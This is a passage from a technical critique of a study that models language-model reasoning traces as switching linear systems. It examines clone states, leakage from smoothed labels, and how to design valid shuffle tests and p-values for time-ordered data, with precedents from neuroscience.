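This makes the test useful for finding clones, which cannot be detected from the likelihood. Clones also distort other results, such as persistence. Suppose a state has a 0.9 chance of continuing, and the fit splits it into two equally common clones that alternate at random. Each clone then has only a 0.45 chance of continuing, so the fitted model looks much less persistent even though its predictions are the same. Harrasse and colleagues prove that clones lower measured persistence in this way, and they offer this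 as an explanation for the sharp fall in persistence they see when the number of states gets too large.

Checking every pair takes six swaps for four states and 21 for seven, all computed from the same table of squared errors. The average drop over all shuffles can easily miss a duplicate state. If two states in a four-state model are duplicates and the other two are very different, most shuffles still cause a large drop.

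Estimated clones never match perfectly, so swapping them will produce a drop slightly above zero on the fitting data. Held-out steps are a better guide. A pair of rare states will show a small drop because the swap changes few steps, but the analyst can correct for this by dividing by the number of steps affected. Swapping maps also has no effect when two states share a map but differ in other ways, such as the size of their noise or what tends to follow them. A zero drop therefore shows that two states are redundant for predicting the next vector, but merging them may still lose other information.

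### Larger drops in late layers mean that the maps' predictions moved apart

Harrasse and colleagues found larger drops in late layers. By the drop identity, this shows only that the predictions of the right and the substituted maps are further apart there, relative to the variance of the next step. The rules themselves may have become more different, or the clusters of inputs may have moved apart while the rules stayed much the same, so that each shuffle requires a longer extrapolation. The larger drops therefore need not mean that the reasoning policy consolidates in late layers.

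The second explanation fits the collapse into a few modes that they describe at the last layer, because a few tight, well-separated clusters produced a drop of about 4 with a gain of 0.01 in the example above. The survey of layers also fits poorly with consolidation. In very deep layers, the transitions between states became less distinctive and the states mixed faster, whereas a consolidating policy should presumably show the opposite.

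The gain at each layer would help distinguish the two explanations. If both the gain and the drop grew with depth, the states would be adding more in late layers. If the gain stayed flat while the drop grew, the more likely reason would be that the clusters had moved apart.

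## Can labels that have seen the next step pass the test without real states?

Yes, they can. The state-swap ablation treats each label as known before the prediction. But Harrasse and colleagues infer their labels by smoothing, which uses the whole trace, including the value that the label then helps to predict. This leakage can produce both a large drop and a large gain in data where nothing is predictable.

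### Smoothed, filtered and centroid labels

A smoothed label is the most probable state given the entire trace. A filtered label comes from the forward pass alone, so it depends only on the current step and the steps before it. A nearest-centroid label depends only on the current step. The analyst averages the vectors in each state to find its centroid, then assigns each new step to the state with the closest centroid.

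The "halve" and "add two" rules from earlier show the difference. Suppose the previous step was clearly in state 1 and the current value is 2. State 1 continues with probability 0.9, so the filtered label is "halve" and the prediction is 1. If the next value turns out to be 3.8, the squared error is 7.84. Smoothing also uses the 3.8, and this evidence for "add two" far outweighs the nine-to-one odds of staying in state 1. The smoothed label is therefore "add two", the prediction is 4, and the squared error is 0.04.

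The smoothed label is almost certainly correct, and it is the better choice for an analyst who wants to know which state the system was in. But the 4 is not a forecast, because nobody could have chosen that label before observing the 3.8.

Harrasse and colleagues use smoothed labels to analyse finished traces and nearest-centroid labels to steer a network while it is generating text, when there are no later steps to use for smoothing. Centroid labels are computed from the current vector alone, so they cannot leak the next step or add information to that vector. They only let the predictor fit a nonlinear relationship, as the two lines did on the x² curve. Filtered labels can add information because they also depend on earlier steps.

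### Pure noise can pass the test

In a long series of independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), no value is informative about the next, so the best forecast is always 0, with an R² of 0. If we label each step by the sign of the next value, the next values average 0.80 after a "plus" label and −0.80 after a "minus" label. Least squares therefore fits a constant map for each label, equal to that label's average.

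| Prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| Labels taken from the next value | 0.64 |
| Pooled map | 0 |
| Time shuffle | −0.64 |
| Full swap | −1.91 |

The two maps' predictions differ by 1.60, which squares to 2.55. By the drop identity, a full swap therefore lowers R² by 2.55. A time shuffle leaves half the labels correct, so it lowers R² by 1.27.

The gain doesn't distinguish these labels from real states. It is 0.64, half the time-shuffle drop, as it would be for real states with the same inputs. Exchanging labels only between steps with similar current values wouldn't help either, because the labels are unrelated to the current value. With four labels, each covering a well-chosen band of next values, R² rises to 0.88. Extra dimensions weaken the effect. If z has three independent dimensions and the label follows the sign of one of them, R² is 0.21.

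Hard clustering can produce these labels. It assigns each step to the map that predicts it best, refits the maps, and repeats. The map at 0.80 predicts best whenever the next value is positive, and refitting it to those steps gives 0.80 again, so the labels and maps stay the same.

Soft EM, the version that Harrasse and colleagues use, is less likely to find states that don't exist. It also models the spread of values around each map, and one bell curve centred on 0 already describes this series perfectly. A second state adds five parameters when z is a single number. With 100,000 steps, the log-likelihood would have to rise by about 29 for the BIC to favour the second state, and chance improvements are usually much smaller. The BIC would therefore often select one state, leaving no labels to shuffle. In simulations with known states, *A sticky Poisson Hidden Markov Model for solving the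 problem of over-segmentation* found that the BIC reliably selected the right number of states, while the highest cross-validated likelihood tended to select too many. Those simulations used 10 or 20 firing rates, though, so they did not test whether the BIC selects one state when a series has only one.

The BIC doesn't help when the noise is not bell-shaped. Suppose each value is +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss, plus a little noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two states describe these two clumps far better than one does, so the BIC will favor two states. If each label is set by the clump the next value falls in, R² is 0.99, the gain is 0.99, and a time shuffle lowers R² by about 2, even though a coin toss still decides the next value. The fitted transition table would reveal the randomness, because each state would be followed by itself only half the time.

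A stricter threshold for labelling doesn't solve the problem. Neuroscientists who fit similar models to recordings of neurons commonly leave a time bin unlabelled unless one state has a probability above 0.8, as *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (Brinkman, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes. This removes ambiguous labels but not leaked ones, because the next value makes leaked labels so certain that they pass the threshold.

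### The leakage depends on which label selects the map

How much this affects the published test depends on whether the state at t or the state at t + 1 governs the move from zₜ to zₜ₊₁. As noted earlier, the paper's equations are inconsistent on this point. In the likelihood used for fitting, the state at t + 1 governs the move, so the evidence for the state at t is mainly how well its map predicts zₜ from zₜ₋₁. But the step that refits the maps pairs the state at t with the move from zₜ to zₜ₊₁.

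In the coin-toss series, each value's label is the clump it falls in. R² is 0.99 if the label at t + 1 selects the map that predicts the value at t + 1, but 0 if the label at t selects that map and the analyst fits the maps accordingly.

The equations for inferring the labels and refitting the maps, read literally, imply the second arrangement. The next value then affects the current label only indirectly, through the transition table. If the next step is clearly in state 1, and states tend to last, the current step is more likely to be in state 1 too. This matters mostly where the evidence from the current and earlier steps is ambiguous. But under the literal reading, the algorithm weights each move by probabilities computed for a different move, which is not proper EM, so one of the equations may be a slip. If the code uses either convention consistently, the leakage is direct, because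 each label depends on how well its map fits the value it will predict.

Harrasse and colleagues do not say that they computed R² on held-out traces. Their closest experiment to a held-out test is a transfer experiment. They trained an encoder on GSM8K, froze it, used it to embed the other benchmarks, and fitted a separate four-state system to each benchmark. They then used the system from one benchmark to predict traces from another. Among GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro, the transferred systems still predicted better than a single linear map.

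This makes it unlikely that the maps had merely memorised their own traces. Leakage is still possible, because the borrowed system also has to label the new traces, and smoothing would use the next value there too. In the normal noise example, maps fitted to one series would score 0.64 on a new series if its labels also came from the next value.

### Scrambling the sentences made the gain negative

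Another of the paper's controls, an order shuffle, provides better evidence against leakage. Harrasse and colleagues scrambled the order of the sentence vectors within each trace and refitted the switching system without retraining the encoder. Brinkman and colleagues describe refitting to shuffled data as a common control in neuroscience, used to check that results disappear once the data are randomised.

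| Benchmark | Network | Mean run, true order | Mean run, scrambled | Gain, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base | 2.16 | 1.32 | −0.437 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distilled | 6.12 | 2.14 | −0.250 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-14B, base | 3.20 | 1.96 | −0.341 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 7.98 | 3.04 | −0.349 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, base | 6.48 | 4.55 | −0.165 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 7.82 | 3.05 | −0.166 |
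| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, base | 2.42 | 2.12 | −0.225 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distilled | 6.05 | 2.59 | −0.229 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-14B, base | 2.82 | 1.87 | −0.217 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 3.45 | 1.84 | −0.220 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, base | 3.91 | 3.71 | −0.047 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 6.79 | 2.14 | −0.233 |

A run is an unbroken stretch of sentences in one state. Scrambling turned all twelve gains from positive to negative.

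Leakage alone would not produce this. Scrambling keeps the same vectors in each trace, so it preserves any clusters among them. A label chosen using the next vector would still indicate that vector's cluster, and the gain would stay positive, as it does in the coin-toss series.

A one-state fit would have had a gain of about zero, because it is the same as the pooled map. These fits must therefore have used several states, and the states made the predictions worse. The same happens in the normal noise example if the analyst keeps the two maps at 0.80 and −0.80 but chooses between them using labels based only on the past. R² is then −0.64, because the labels are no better than guesses and each wrong guess produces a large error.

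So if Harrasse and colleagues scored both orders the same way, their scoring probably leaks little, though a larger loss could hide a small leak. The order shuffle also doesn't show that the states are discrete, because it would remove the gain on the x² curve too, which has no states.

The run lengths are less clear-cut. Averaged over the six rows for each kind of network, scrambling cut the mean run from 6.4 sentences to 2.5 for the distilled networks, but only from 3.5 to 2.6 for the base networks. For the base Llama network on MATH-500, it hardly changed. If a trace used two states equally often and in random order, its runs would average two sentences. With five states, they would average 1.25. Random switching between equally used states therefore doesn't explain a mean of 3.71 in scrambled traces. Most traces may have stayed in one state most of the time. If 84% of the steps were in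 one state and the rest in another, random order would give runs of about 3.7. Smoothing can also lengthen runs by overruling brief switches supported by weak evidence.

On MMLU-Pro, some of the difference in run length between base and distilled models remained when the sentences were scrambled. The distilled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had runs 10.6 sentences longer than those of its base model in the true order and 3.8 longer in scrambled order. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference fell from 5.8 to 3.8, so about two thirds of it did not depend on sentence order.

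### The controls on the encoder and the prior

The next step can also influence the result through the encoder, which learned to place neighbouring sentences close together, perhaps on the same traces the researchers later scored. Retraining the encoder on random non-adjacent pairs, as described earlier, removes this influence. After retraining, with five states and three random seeds, the gap in persistence between distilled and base networks widened in 9 of the 12 combinations, mostly because the base networks' states became less persistent. For Qwen2.5-14B on MATH-500, the gap almost vanished, with staying probabilities of 0.66 and 0.65.

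For this control, Harrasse and colleagues report how long states last and how far the transition table departs from random switching, but not the gain or the state-swap drop. The control therefore supports their claims about persistence more than it supports the ablation. They also fitted a switching system to principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, which are found without training on pairs. That version predicted about as well in some settings but tended to break the traces into many short-lived states.

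As another control, Harrasse and colleagues varied the strength, κ, of the prior on the transition table from 0 to 5. They describe this prior as encouraging persistence. The effective number of states never changed by more than 0.10, and two measures of the transition table changed by less than 0.01.

However, it was already clear from the paper's formula that the prior is not the source of the persistence. The prior adds the same number, κ, to the count of every transition, which pulls the probabilities towards equality, not towards staying. In a five-state fit where one state has 10,000 recorded transitions, 8,000 of them to itself, the strongest setting only lowers that state's staying probability from 0.800 to 0.7985.

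### Neuroscientists call this double dipping

Selecting something and then testing it on the same data is a familiar error in other fields. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues named it double dipping in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They count sorting data into groups as selection, and assigning labels to steps is a kind of sorting.

Their main example used brain scans of people who viewed pictures of objects while performing one of two judgment tasks. They used all the scans to select the small volumes of brain tissue (voxels) that responded differently between conditions, and only then divided the scans into a training half and a test half. A classifier could apparently identify both the kind of object and the task from the test half with over 90% accuracy. They got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

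When they selected the voxels with independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance (50%). On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. So the circular analysis had exaggerated one real effect and produced a spurious one, and it was impossible to tell them apart from the inflated scores.

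Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis with this error, and another 14% gave too little information to judge. The distortion may be small or may not affect a paper's main claim, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all of these papers' main claims were wrong.

Statisticians have studied this problem for clusters. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, generated 100 points of pure noise, grouped them into three clusters, and applied a standard test for a difference in means between two of the clusters. Over 2,000 datasets, the test produced far too many false positives, because the clustering algorithm had already put similar points together.

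Splitting the data did not fix this. When the clusters came from one half and each point in the other half was assigned to a cluster by its nearest neighbours in the first, the test on the second half was still badly wrong, because each point's own value determined its cluster and the test then compared those same values. Held-out traces with smoothed labels have the same flaw, because the values to be predicted still help determine the labels, even though the maps come from other data.

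Gao and colleagues correct the test by accounting for the clustering. They move the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their centres, and find the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters. In one example, the observed distance is 4 and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. The test then compares 4 only with the distances of at least 2.8 that noise would produce. The method assumes independent points with a known noise level, though they also discuss the case where it is unknown, and *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) extends this work. Successive sentences in a trace are not independent, so the test can't be applied directly to switching systems.

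### Running the ablation without leakage

A switching system allows a simpler remedy. The next value is the outcome under test, so the analyst only has to keep it out of the labelling. The labelling can safely use the current value, because the maps already take it as an input.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which researchers group neurons by their activity before a manipulation and then test how the activity changed. Neurons with low initial readings can appear to respond with an increase simply because some of those readings were low by chance. States whose maps only add a constant to the current value could show the same false difference. A map with its own slope can account for this return towards the average, so one pooled line would capture it and the states would add nothing.

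The test would then run as follows:

1. Divide the traces into two sets, keeping all traces of the same question together.
2. Use the first set to train the encoder, choose K, and fit the maps, the transition table and the pooled map.
3. In the second set, run only the forward pass. For each move from t to t + 1, compute the probability of each state from the steps up to t.
4. Predict each next step, and compute the gain over the pooled map.
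5. Shuffle the state probabilities among the steps, keeping each step's set together, and compute the drop.

If the state at t + 1 governs the move, the filtered label at t + 1 would cause a leak in the third step because it uses the value at t + 1, even though it ignores everything later. The analyst should instead use the transition table to project the filtered probabilities at t one step ahead.

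Averaging the maps' predictions, weighted by these probabilities, is also better than using hard labels, which keep only the most probable state. On the normal noise series, with the maps at 0.80 and −0.80, the past gives each state a probability of one half. The weighted prediction is therefore 0, R² is 0, and both the gain and the drop disappear. Hard labels would also remove the drop, but their R² of −0.64 would wrongly suggest that the states harm prediction, when they only fail to improve it.

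Real states will score lower with filtered labels than with smoothed ones. In the system with "halve" and "add two", the state switches on about 13% of steps. An analyst who always knew the previous state could do no better than guess that it continues, and would be wrong at every switch. A smaller drop with filtered labels therefore doesn't prove that the original drop came from leakage. A drop near zero would be much more worrying, particularly for states that are supposed to last.

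Smoothing is acceptable if the analyst holds out something other than the future. *When predict can also explain* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2024) examines co-smoothing, which infers hidden states from some neurons over the full recording and scores the predictions on other neurons. For a language model, the analyst could set aside some dimensions of the activation before training the encoder, then predict them from the states. This would test whether the states are informative about the held-out dimensions at the same moment, not whether they forecast the next sentence.

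A good score on held-out data would still not show that each state is real. Dabholkar and Barak generated data from a known system with four states and fitted 400 models with between 4 and 15 states. All 400 scored well on the held-out neurons, but some had extra states that the true system lacked, with their own patterns of switching. These extra states did not worsen the predictions because their outputs matched those of real states, much like the clones described earlier.

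They found that these models did worse when they had to learn the outputs of new neurons from only a few recordings, six in one experiment. A model with redundant states has to divide the same few recordings among more states, so it estimates each state's output less accurately. An analyst could run a similar test on a switching system by keeping the labelling rule fixed, refitting the maps on a handful of traces, and comparing how well models with different numbers of states predict the remaining traces.

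## Which shuffles suit data ordered in time?

Even labels computed without data from the next step need a fair comparison. Shuffling labels across time is a poor comparison when they come in runs, because it breaks up the runs.

Every permutation test relies on *exchangeability*, which means that if the null hypothesis (the explanation the test tries to reject) is true, every arrangement the shuffle can produce was as likely as the one observed. *How do my distributions differ?* illustrates this with paired data, where researchers measure each participant under two conditions. Two readings from one person tend to resemble each other, so a valid shuffle swaps the two condition labels within a participant but never moves readings between participants.

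Neighbouring sentences in a trace also resemble each other, and their labels come in runs. Take a trace of 12 steps with these labels:

1 1 1 1 2 2 2 1 1 1 2 2

The state switches three times. A time shuffle can arrange these seven 1s and five 2s in 792 ways, which have 5.8 switches on average, and only 60 of them have three or fewer. The test therefore compares the original labels almost entirely with labels that switch more often. If the model performs better with the original labels, the analyst can reject the hypothesis that the labels are random noise, but not the hypothesis that any equally persistent labels would work as well.

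### Unrelated series often look related

Persistent labels can match persistent data by chance. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, simulated 1,000 pairs of unrelated two-state series, each 300 steps long. At every step, each series had a 0.1 chance of jumping to a random state. For most pairs, Fisher's exact test, which treats the steps as independent, wrongly indicated a relationship. Long runs in the two series often overlap, and a single overlap adds many matching steps. For series like these, 300 steps provide about as much evidence as 31 independent ones.

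Psychologists have had a dispute about exactly this problem. Many studies report that attention switches between objects rhythmically, three to eight times a second. They measure how accurately people detect a target at various delays after a cue, compute how strongly accuracy oscillates at each frequency, and compare the result with the same data after a time shuffle. Brookshire (2022), in *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure*, pointed out that the shuffle removes structure of every kind, so a slow drift can pass for a rhythm. He simulated 1,000 experiments for each of four kinds of data without any rhythm, and counted how often two published versions of the analysis found one:

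| Simulated accuracy over time | Time shuffle, version A | Time shuffle, version B | Autoregressive surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 8.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Random ups and downs, the same in every trial | 21.9% | 47.0% | 3.8% |
| Random walk | 46.0% | 83.5% | 4.4% |
| Each value partly carried over from the last | 22.6% | 73.8% | 2.7% |

The last column shows Brookshire's alternative. It fits a model in which each value is a fraction of the previous one plus noise, generates artificial series from that model, and compares the real data with them. The artificial series are persistent but have no rhythm, so persistence alone no longer produces a positive result.

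Brookshire found no evidence of rhythms when he applied his alternatives to published datasets, though the rhythms may still exist. Chota, Leto and colleagues (2022), in *Attention rhythmically samples multi-feature objects in working memory*, analysed data from 23 people with both a time shuffle and Brookshire's method. The results partly differed, but both analyses showed fluctuations in the same slow range. *Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales* reports both rhythmic and aperiodic structure across five experiments. Whether or not attention is rhythmic, a time shuffle can't distinguish a rhythm from other structure in time.

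An analyst could test a switching model in a similar way by simulating traces from the pooled map and its noise, fitting a switching model to them, and checking whether the real traces give a larger gain. The simulated traces would be persistent but follow a single linear rule.

### Shuffles that keep the runs

Other shuffles preserve more of the label sequence. The table applies each of them to the 12 labels above:

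| Shuffle | One possible result | Switches | Arrangements, with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 1 1 1 2 2 | 3 | |
| Time shuffle | 1 1 2 1 1 2 2 1 1 2 2 1 | 6 | 792 |
| Circular shift by three | 1 2 2 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 1 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Blocks of four, reordered | 1 1 2 2 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Labels from another trace | 1 1 1 2 2 1 1 2 2 | 3 | one per available trace |

A circular shift moves every label the same number of places and wraps those that pass the end around to the start. It tests the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the activations, however persistent both are. In *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, Murray, Amjad and colleagues (2026) matched the shuffle to the variable, using circular permutations to test whether dopamine in monkeys followed performance states lasting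 tens of trials, and ordinary permutations to test for an effect of the previous trial's outcome.

A circular shift wraps the series around, making its first and last points neighbours, and Yuan and Shou (2024) explain in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* that this can distort the series. In the example, the shift splits a run of three 1s between the two ends and adds a switch. The distortion is worse for a reasoning trace, which typically starts by defining the problem and ends with an answer, because the shift gives the opening sentences the labels of the final ones. One short trace also allows few shifts. With 12 arrangements, the p-value can't be lower than 1/12, or 0.083. Shifting each of many traces by its own random amount removes that limit.

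Block permutation cuts the label sequence into blocks and reorders them. Its null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the activations and that their persistence hardly extends beyond one block. The test is only approximate because cutting splits some runs of identical labels, and rejoining the blocks creates new switches or merges runs. Longer blocks disrupt fewer runs but allow fewer arrangements. Three blocks have only six possible orders, so a single trace can't give a p-value below 0.17.

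The analyst can also give each trace the whole label sequence of another trace, which tests whether any trace's labels would predict as well as its own. This preserves the runs and their order, so the labels don't have to behave the same way throughout a trace. *Kernel-based joint independence tests for multivariate stationary and non-stationary time series* likewise uses random shifts for one long stationary series and permutes whole series when several are available, even if they change over time. Four traces of equal length have 24 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.042.

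Traces rarely have equal lengths, though. In the table, the borrowed sequence has nine labels for 12 steps. Ignoring the last three steps would leave out the end of the trace, and stretching the labels to fit would lengthen the runs. Exchanging labels only between traces of similar length avoids both problems if there are enough traces. Also, if every trace goes through the same states in the same order, borrowed labels will be nearly right and the drop will be small, even if the states are real. The same happens if labels move only between steps at the same position in their traces.

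All of these null hypotheses assume that the labels could be unrelated to the activations, but fitted labels are always related to them because the algorithm computes the labels from the activations. On the x² curve, where the sign of x determines the label, the original labels would easily outperform shifted, reordered and borrowed ones. A drop that remains under these shuffles therefore has some cause other than persistence, but that cause need not be discrete states.

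### A shift test without the wrap-around

Harris's solution is to shift the labels without bringing any back to the start. For a switching model, the analyst would drop N steps from each end of the activations and slide the full label sequence past the part that remains, from N steps early to N steps late. At each of the 2N + 1 alignments, the frozen maps give an R². Let m be the number of alignments, including the true one, that score at least as well as the true one. If the labels are unrelated to the activations and stationary (their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time), then

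P(m ≤ M) ≤ M / (N + 1)

With N = 19 there are 39 alignments, and the true one must beat all the others to reach the 0.05 level.

The chance of this is at most 1/20. Two alignments at most 19 steps apart can't both beat every other alignment within 19 steps, because each would have to beat the other. Any 20 successive alignments therefore contain at most one such winner, and stationarity makes each of them equally likely to be it. The chance can be higher than 1/39 because neighbouring alignments have similar scores, so the scores form hills, whose tops can be more common than one in 39.

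In Harris's simulations, the test wrongly found a relationship in 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs. When the two series also made occasional joint jumps to a shared state, it detected the relationship in 869 of 1,000 pairs. Yuan and Shou devised the same test independently and compared it with older methods on ten simulated systems. In the eight that were stationary, or appeared to be, the test's false-positive rate never exceeded 5%. Every other method, including circular shifts and block resampling, exceeded 5% in at least one of them. However, the test misses more real relationships than the other methods in some systems, partly because it discards data.

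Reasoning traces lose a large share of their sentences this way. With N = 19, a trace of 39 sentences leaves only one to score, and a trace of 144 leaves 106. The bound also requires either the labels or the activations to be stationary, and neither is stationary if the trace moves from a problem to an answer. A researcher with hundreds of traces will usually do better to swap label sequences between traces.

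### The closest precedent comes from hippocampal recordings

In a rat's hippocampus, neurons called place cells each fire when the rat is at a particular position. When the rat pauses, many of them fire together in short bursts, and some bursts repeat the order in which the cells fired as the rat ran, which neuroscientists call replay. The standard way to detect replay is to learn each cell's position from recordings of the running rat, then check whether a burst traces out a path.

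Maboudi, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering temporal structure in hippocampal output patterns*, looked for replay without using the running data. They fitted hidden Markov models with 30 states to the bursts alone, in 18 sessions from three rats. Such a model has a transition table, as a switching system does, but no dynamics maps. In their place it has an observation model, which gives each neuron's expected firing rate in each state. The test went as follows:

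1. Fit the model to four fifths of the bursts.
2. Compute how probable the model makes each of the remaining bursts.
3. Keep the observation model fixed, and shuffle the entries within each row of the transition table, except those on the diagonal.
4. Compute the burst's probability again, and repeat the shuffle 5,000 times.
5. Count the burst as replay if the original table beats a large enough share of the shuffled ones.

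The diagonal of the transition table contains each state's chance of continuing. Suppose one row of a three-state table is 0.80, 0.15, 0.05, where 0.80 is the chance of staying. A burst that stays in this state for four time bins makes three such transitions, with probability 0.8³ = 0.51. If a shuffle replaced the 0.80 with 0.05, that probability would fall to 0.0001, and the burst would look highly structured even though it never changed state. Keeping the diagonal fixed leaves the probability at 0.51 under every shuffle, so only bursts that move between states in a typical order can pass. Shuffling the labels in time destroys both persistence and order, so a burst that stays in one state can still look structured.

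An analyst could run this test on a switching system by shuffling the off-diagonal entries within each row of the transition table, keeping the dynamics maps fixed, and predicting held-out traces with filtered labels. This would show whether the order of the states helps prediction. With two states, each row has only one off-diagonal entry, so there is nothing to shuffle. There are eight possible arrangements with three states and 1,296 with four.

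The standard method classified 1,064 of 1,883 bursts, or 57%, as replay. Maboudi and colleagues set their own threshold to select the same share, and the two methods then agreed on 60.9% of the bursts. This agreement is statistically significant but weak, since two unrelated methods that each select 57% would agree on about 51%. People who inspected the bursts by eye marked 24% as replay. When both thresholds were adjusted to select 24%, the methods agreed with each other, and each agreed with the human judgments, on about 70% of bursts, compared with about 64% expected by chance.

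Some of the disagreement may favour the hidden Markov model. In one experiment, a rat explored two mazes on the same day, and some bursts that only the model detected were replays of the other maze. The standard method, which used place cells mapped in the current maze, treated them as noise.

### Time shuffles did worst in a comparison of replay tests

Shuffles are hard to compare because nobody knows for certain which bursts are replay. Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, addressed this with recordings from five rats that ran on two tracks. If a burst replays a path along one track, its overall activity, ignoring order, should also match that track better than the other. They judged the quality of the detected bursts by the strength of this match, and estimated false positives by scrambling cell identities.

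One study of neural replay compared four shuffles. Three used circular shifts, applied to each cell's spikes, to its map of positions, or to the decoded positions. The fourth randomly reordered the time bins within a burst, much as a time shuffle reorders labels. At the usual 0.05 threshold, reordering the bins appeared to find the most replay, but it also gave the most false positives. With thresholds adjusted to give every method a 5% false-positive rate, it identified the fewest bursts as replay, and those bursts matched their tracks least well. Cells fire in rapid volleys, so successive bins aren't independent, and a shuffle has to preserve that dependence.

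Requiring a burst to pass several shuffles worked better than relying on one. At a 5% false-positive rate, a single shuffle detected 32% of bursts and a pair detected 35%, because the pair needed a much less strict threshold. Takigawa and colleagues also found that they substantially underestimated false positives when they used data scrambled along the same dimension as the shuffle, whether time or position. Checking a time-shuffle test on time-shuffled labels would underestimate false positives for the same reason.

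Different shuffles can also show which feature of the data a result depends on. Lang, La Camera and Fontanini (2023), in *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making*, fitted hidden Markov models to neurons in the taste cortex of mice that chose a direction according to a taste. Some states corresponded to the taste, some to the direction it signalled and some to the movement, and they appeared in that order in 86% of the trials that contained at least two kinds. They then scrambled the recordings and fitted new models. One scramble shifted each neuron's activity separately, which kept its pattern over time but broke its coordination with the other neurons. The other moved segments of simultaneous activity, which kept the coordination but broke the pattern over time. With either scramble, the models still found nearly as many states that appeared to code for something,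 but the states no longer came in a clear order. The order was therefore much better evidence than the number of interpretable states.

### Fifty shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.0196

Harrasse and colleagues report the state-swap drop as an average over 50 shuffles, not as a p-value. To turn it into one, an analyst would use

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of shuffles and the count is how many of them predict at least as well as the original labels. Even if the original labels win every time, 50 shuffles give 1/51, or 0.0196.

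Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why the extra 1s are needed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If the null hypothesis is true, the original score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(B + 1), not zero. Leaving out the 1s raises the false positive rate, which would be 3/51, or 5.9%, with 50 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05.

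The error is small for one test but serious for many. In Phipson and Smyth's example, researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and no gene has any effect. About 30 genes would still get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove them. Maboudi and colleagues left out the 1s too, but with 5,000 shuffles this changes each p-value by at most 0.0002.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the shuffled arrangements are all effectively different from one another and from the original. If some can repeat, the formula gives a slightly higher p-value than necessary, which is the safer error. The proof assumes exchangeability, so running more shuffles doesn't correct for an unsuitable shuffling method.

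Fifty shuffles are enough to estimate an average drop, but too few for p-values corrected across many fits. Harrasse and colleagues' main comparisons cover 24 combinations of network and benchmark. The simplest correction for 24 tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0021, which takes at least 479 shuffles to reach. In a simulation of brain rhythms, *How to Evaluate Phase Differences between Trial Groups in Ongoing Electrophysiological Signals* found that permutation tests detected a real effect only about 60% of the time with 10 or 100 shuffles, and that detection kept improving up to 10,000. It is easy to run 10,000 shuffles in a state-swap ablation, unless it is a map shuffle with too few states to produce that many different ones.

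### Traces, not steps, are the independent units

A dataset of 1,000 traces with 100 sentences each has 100,000 steps, but they aren't independent observations, because the sentences of a trace share a question, a style and any early mistake. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* describes a single pair of time series as information from only one trial, however many time points it has. Treating the steps as independent would make even a trivial drop look highly significant.

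The analyst should therefore calculate one result per trace, or per small group of traces. For example, 40 traces on different questions can form 20 pairs of equal length. For each pair, the analyst adds up the squared errors with the right labels, then again with the two traces' labels swapped. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the right labels should give the smaller total in about half of the pairs, and the probability that they do so in 15 or more is only 0.02. This calculation is valid however strongly the sentences within a trace depend on one another. If the network answered each question several times, the independent unit is the question, because traces on the same question also resemble each other.

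### A memoryless comparison cannot test for a Markov chain

Harrasse and colleagues also use shuffled labels to check their model's assumption that the states form a first-order Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. In such a chain, the transition table T also determines the probabilities two steps ahead. To get the chance of going from state i to state j in two steps, we multiply the chances of the two single steps for each possible state in between, then add the products. In matrix form this is T², a rule known as the Chapman–Kolmogorov relation.

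To measure departures from it, Harrasse and colleagues count the two-step transitions in the labels, put them in a table T₂, and compute

residual = ‖T² − T₂‖ / ‖T₂‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They compare this residual with the residual for shuffled labels, which keep the frequency of each state but have no memory. The networks trained for reasoning mostly have much smaller residuals than their shuffled versions, while the base networks are more scattered. Harrasse and colleagues take this as support for a first-order chain.

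The comparison can't support that claim, because labels without memory are also a first-order Markov chain. Every row of their transition table is the same, so T² equals T, and the two-step table also equals T. Shuffled labels therefore satisfy the relation, apart from sampling noise, and scoring better than shuffled labels can't show that the original labels are closer to a Markov chain.

The large difference may come from how the residual for shuffled labels was calculated, which the paper doesn't explain. If T was re-estimated from the shuffled labels, both residuals could be mostly noise. If the original T was kept, almost any persistent labels would have a lower residual than the same labels shuffled. For example, two states that alternate in runs of exactly ten steps don't form a first-order chain, because the chance of a switch depends on how long the run has lasted. Yet their residual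 is only 0.03, compared with 0.64 for shuffled labels scored against the original T.

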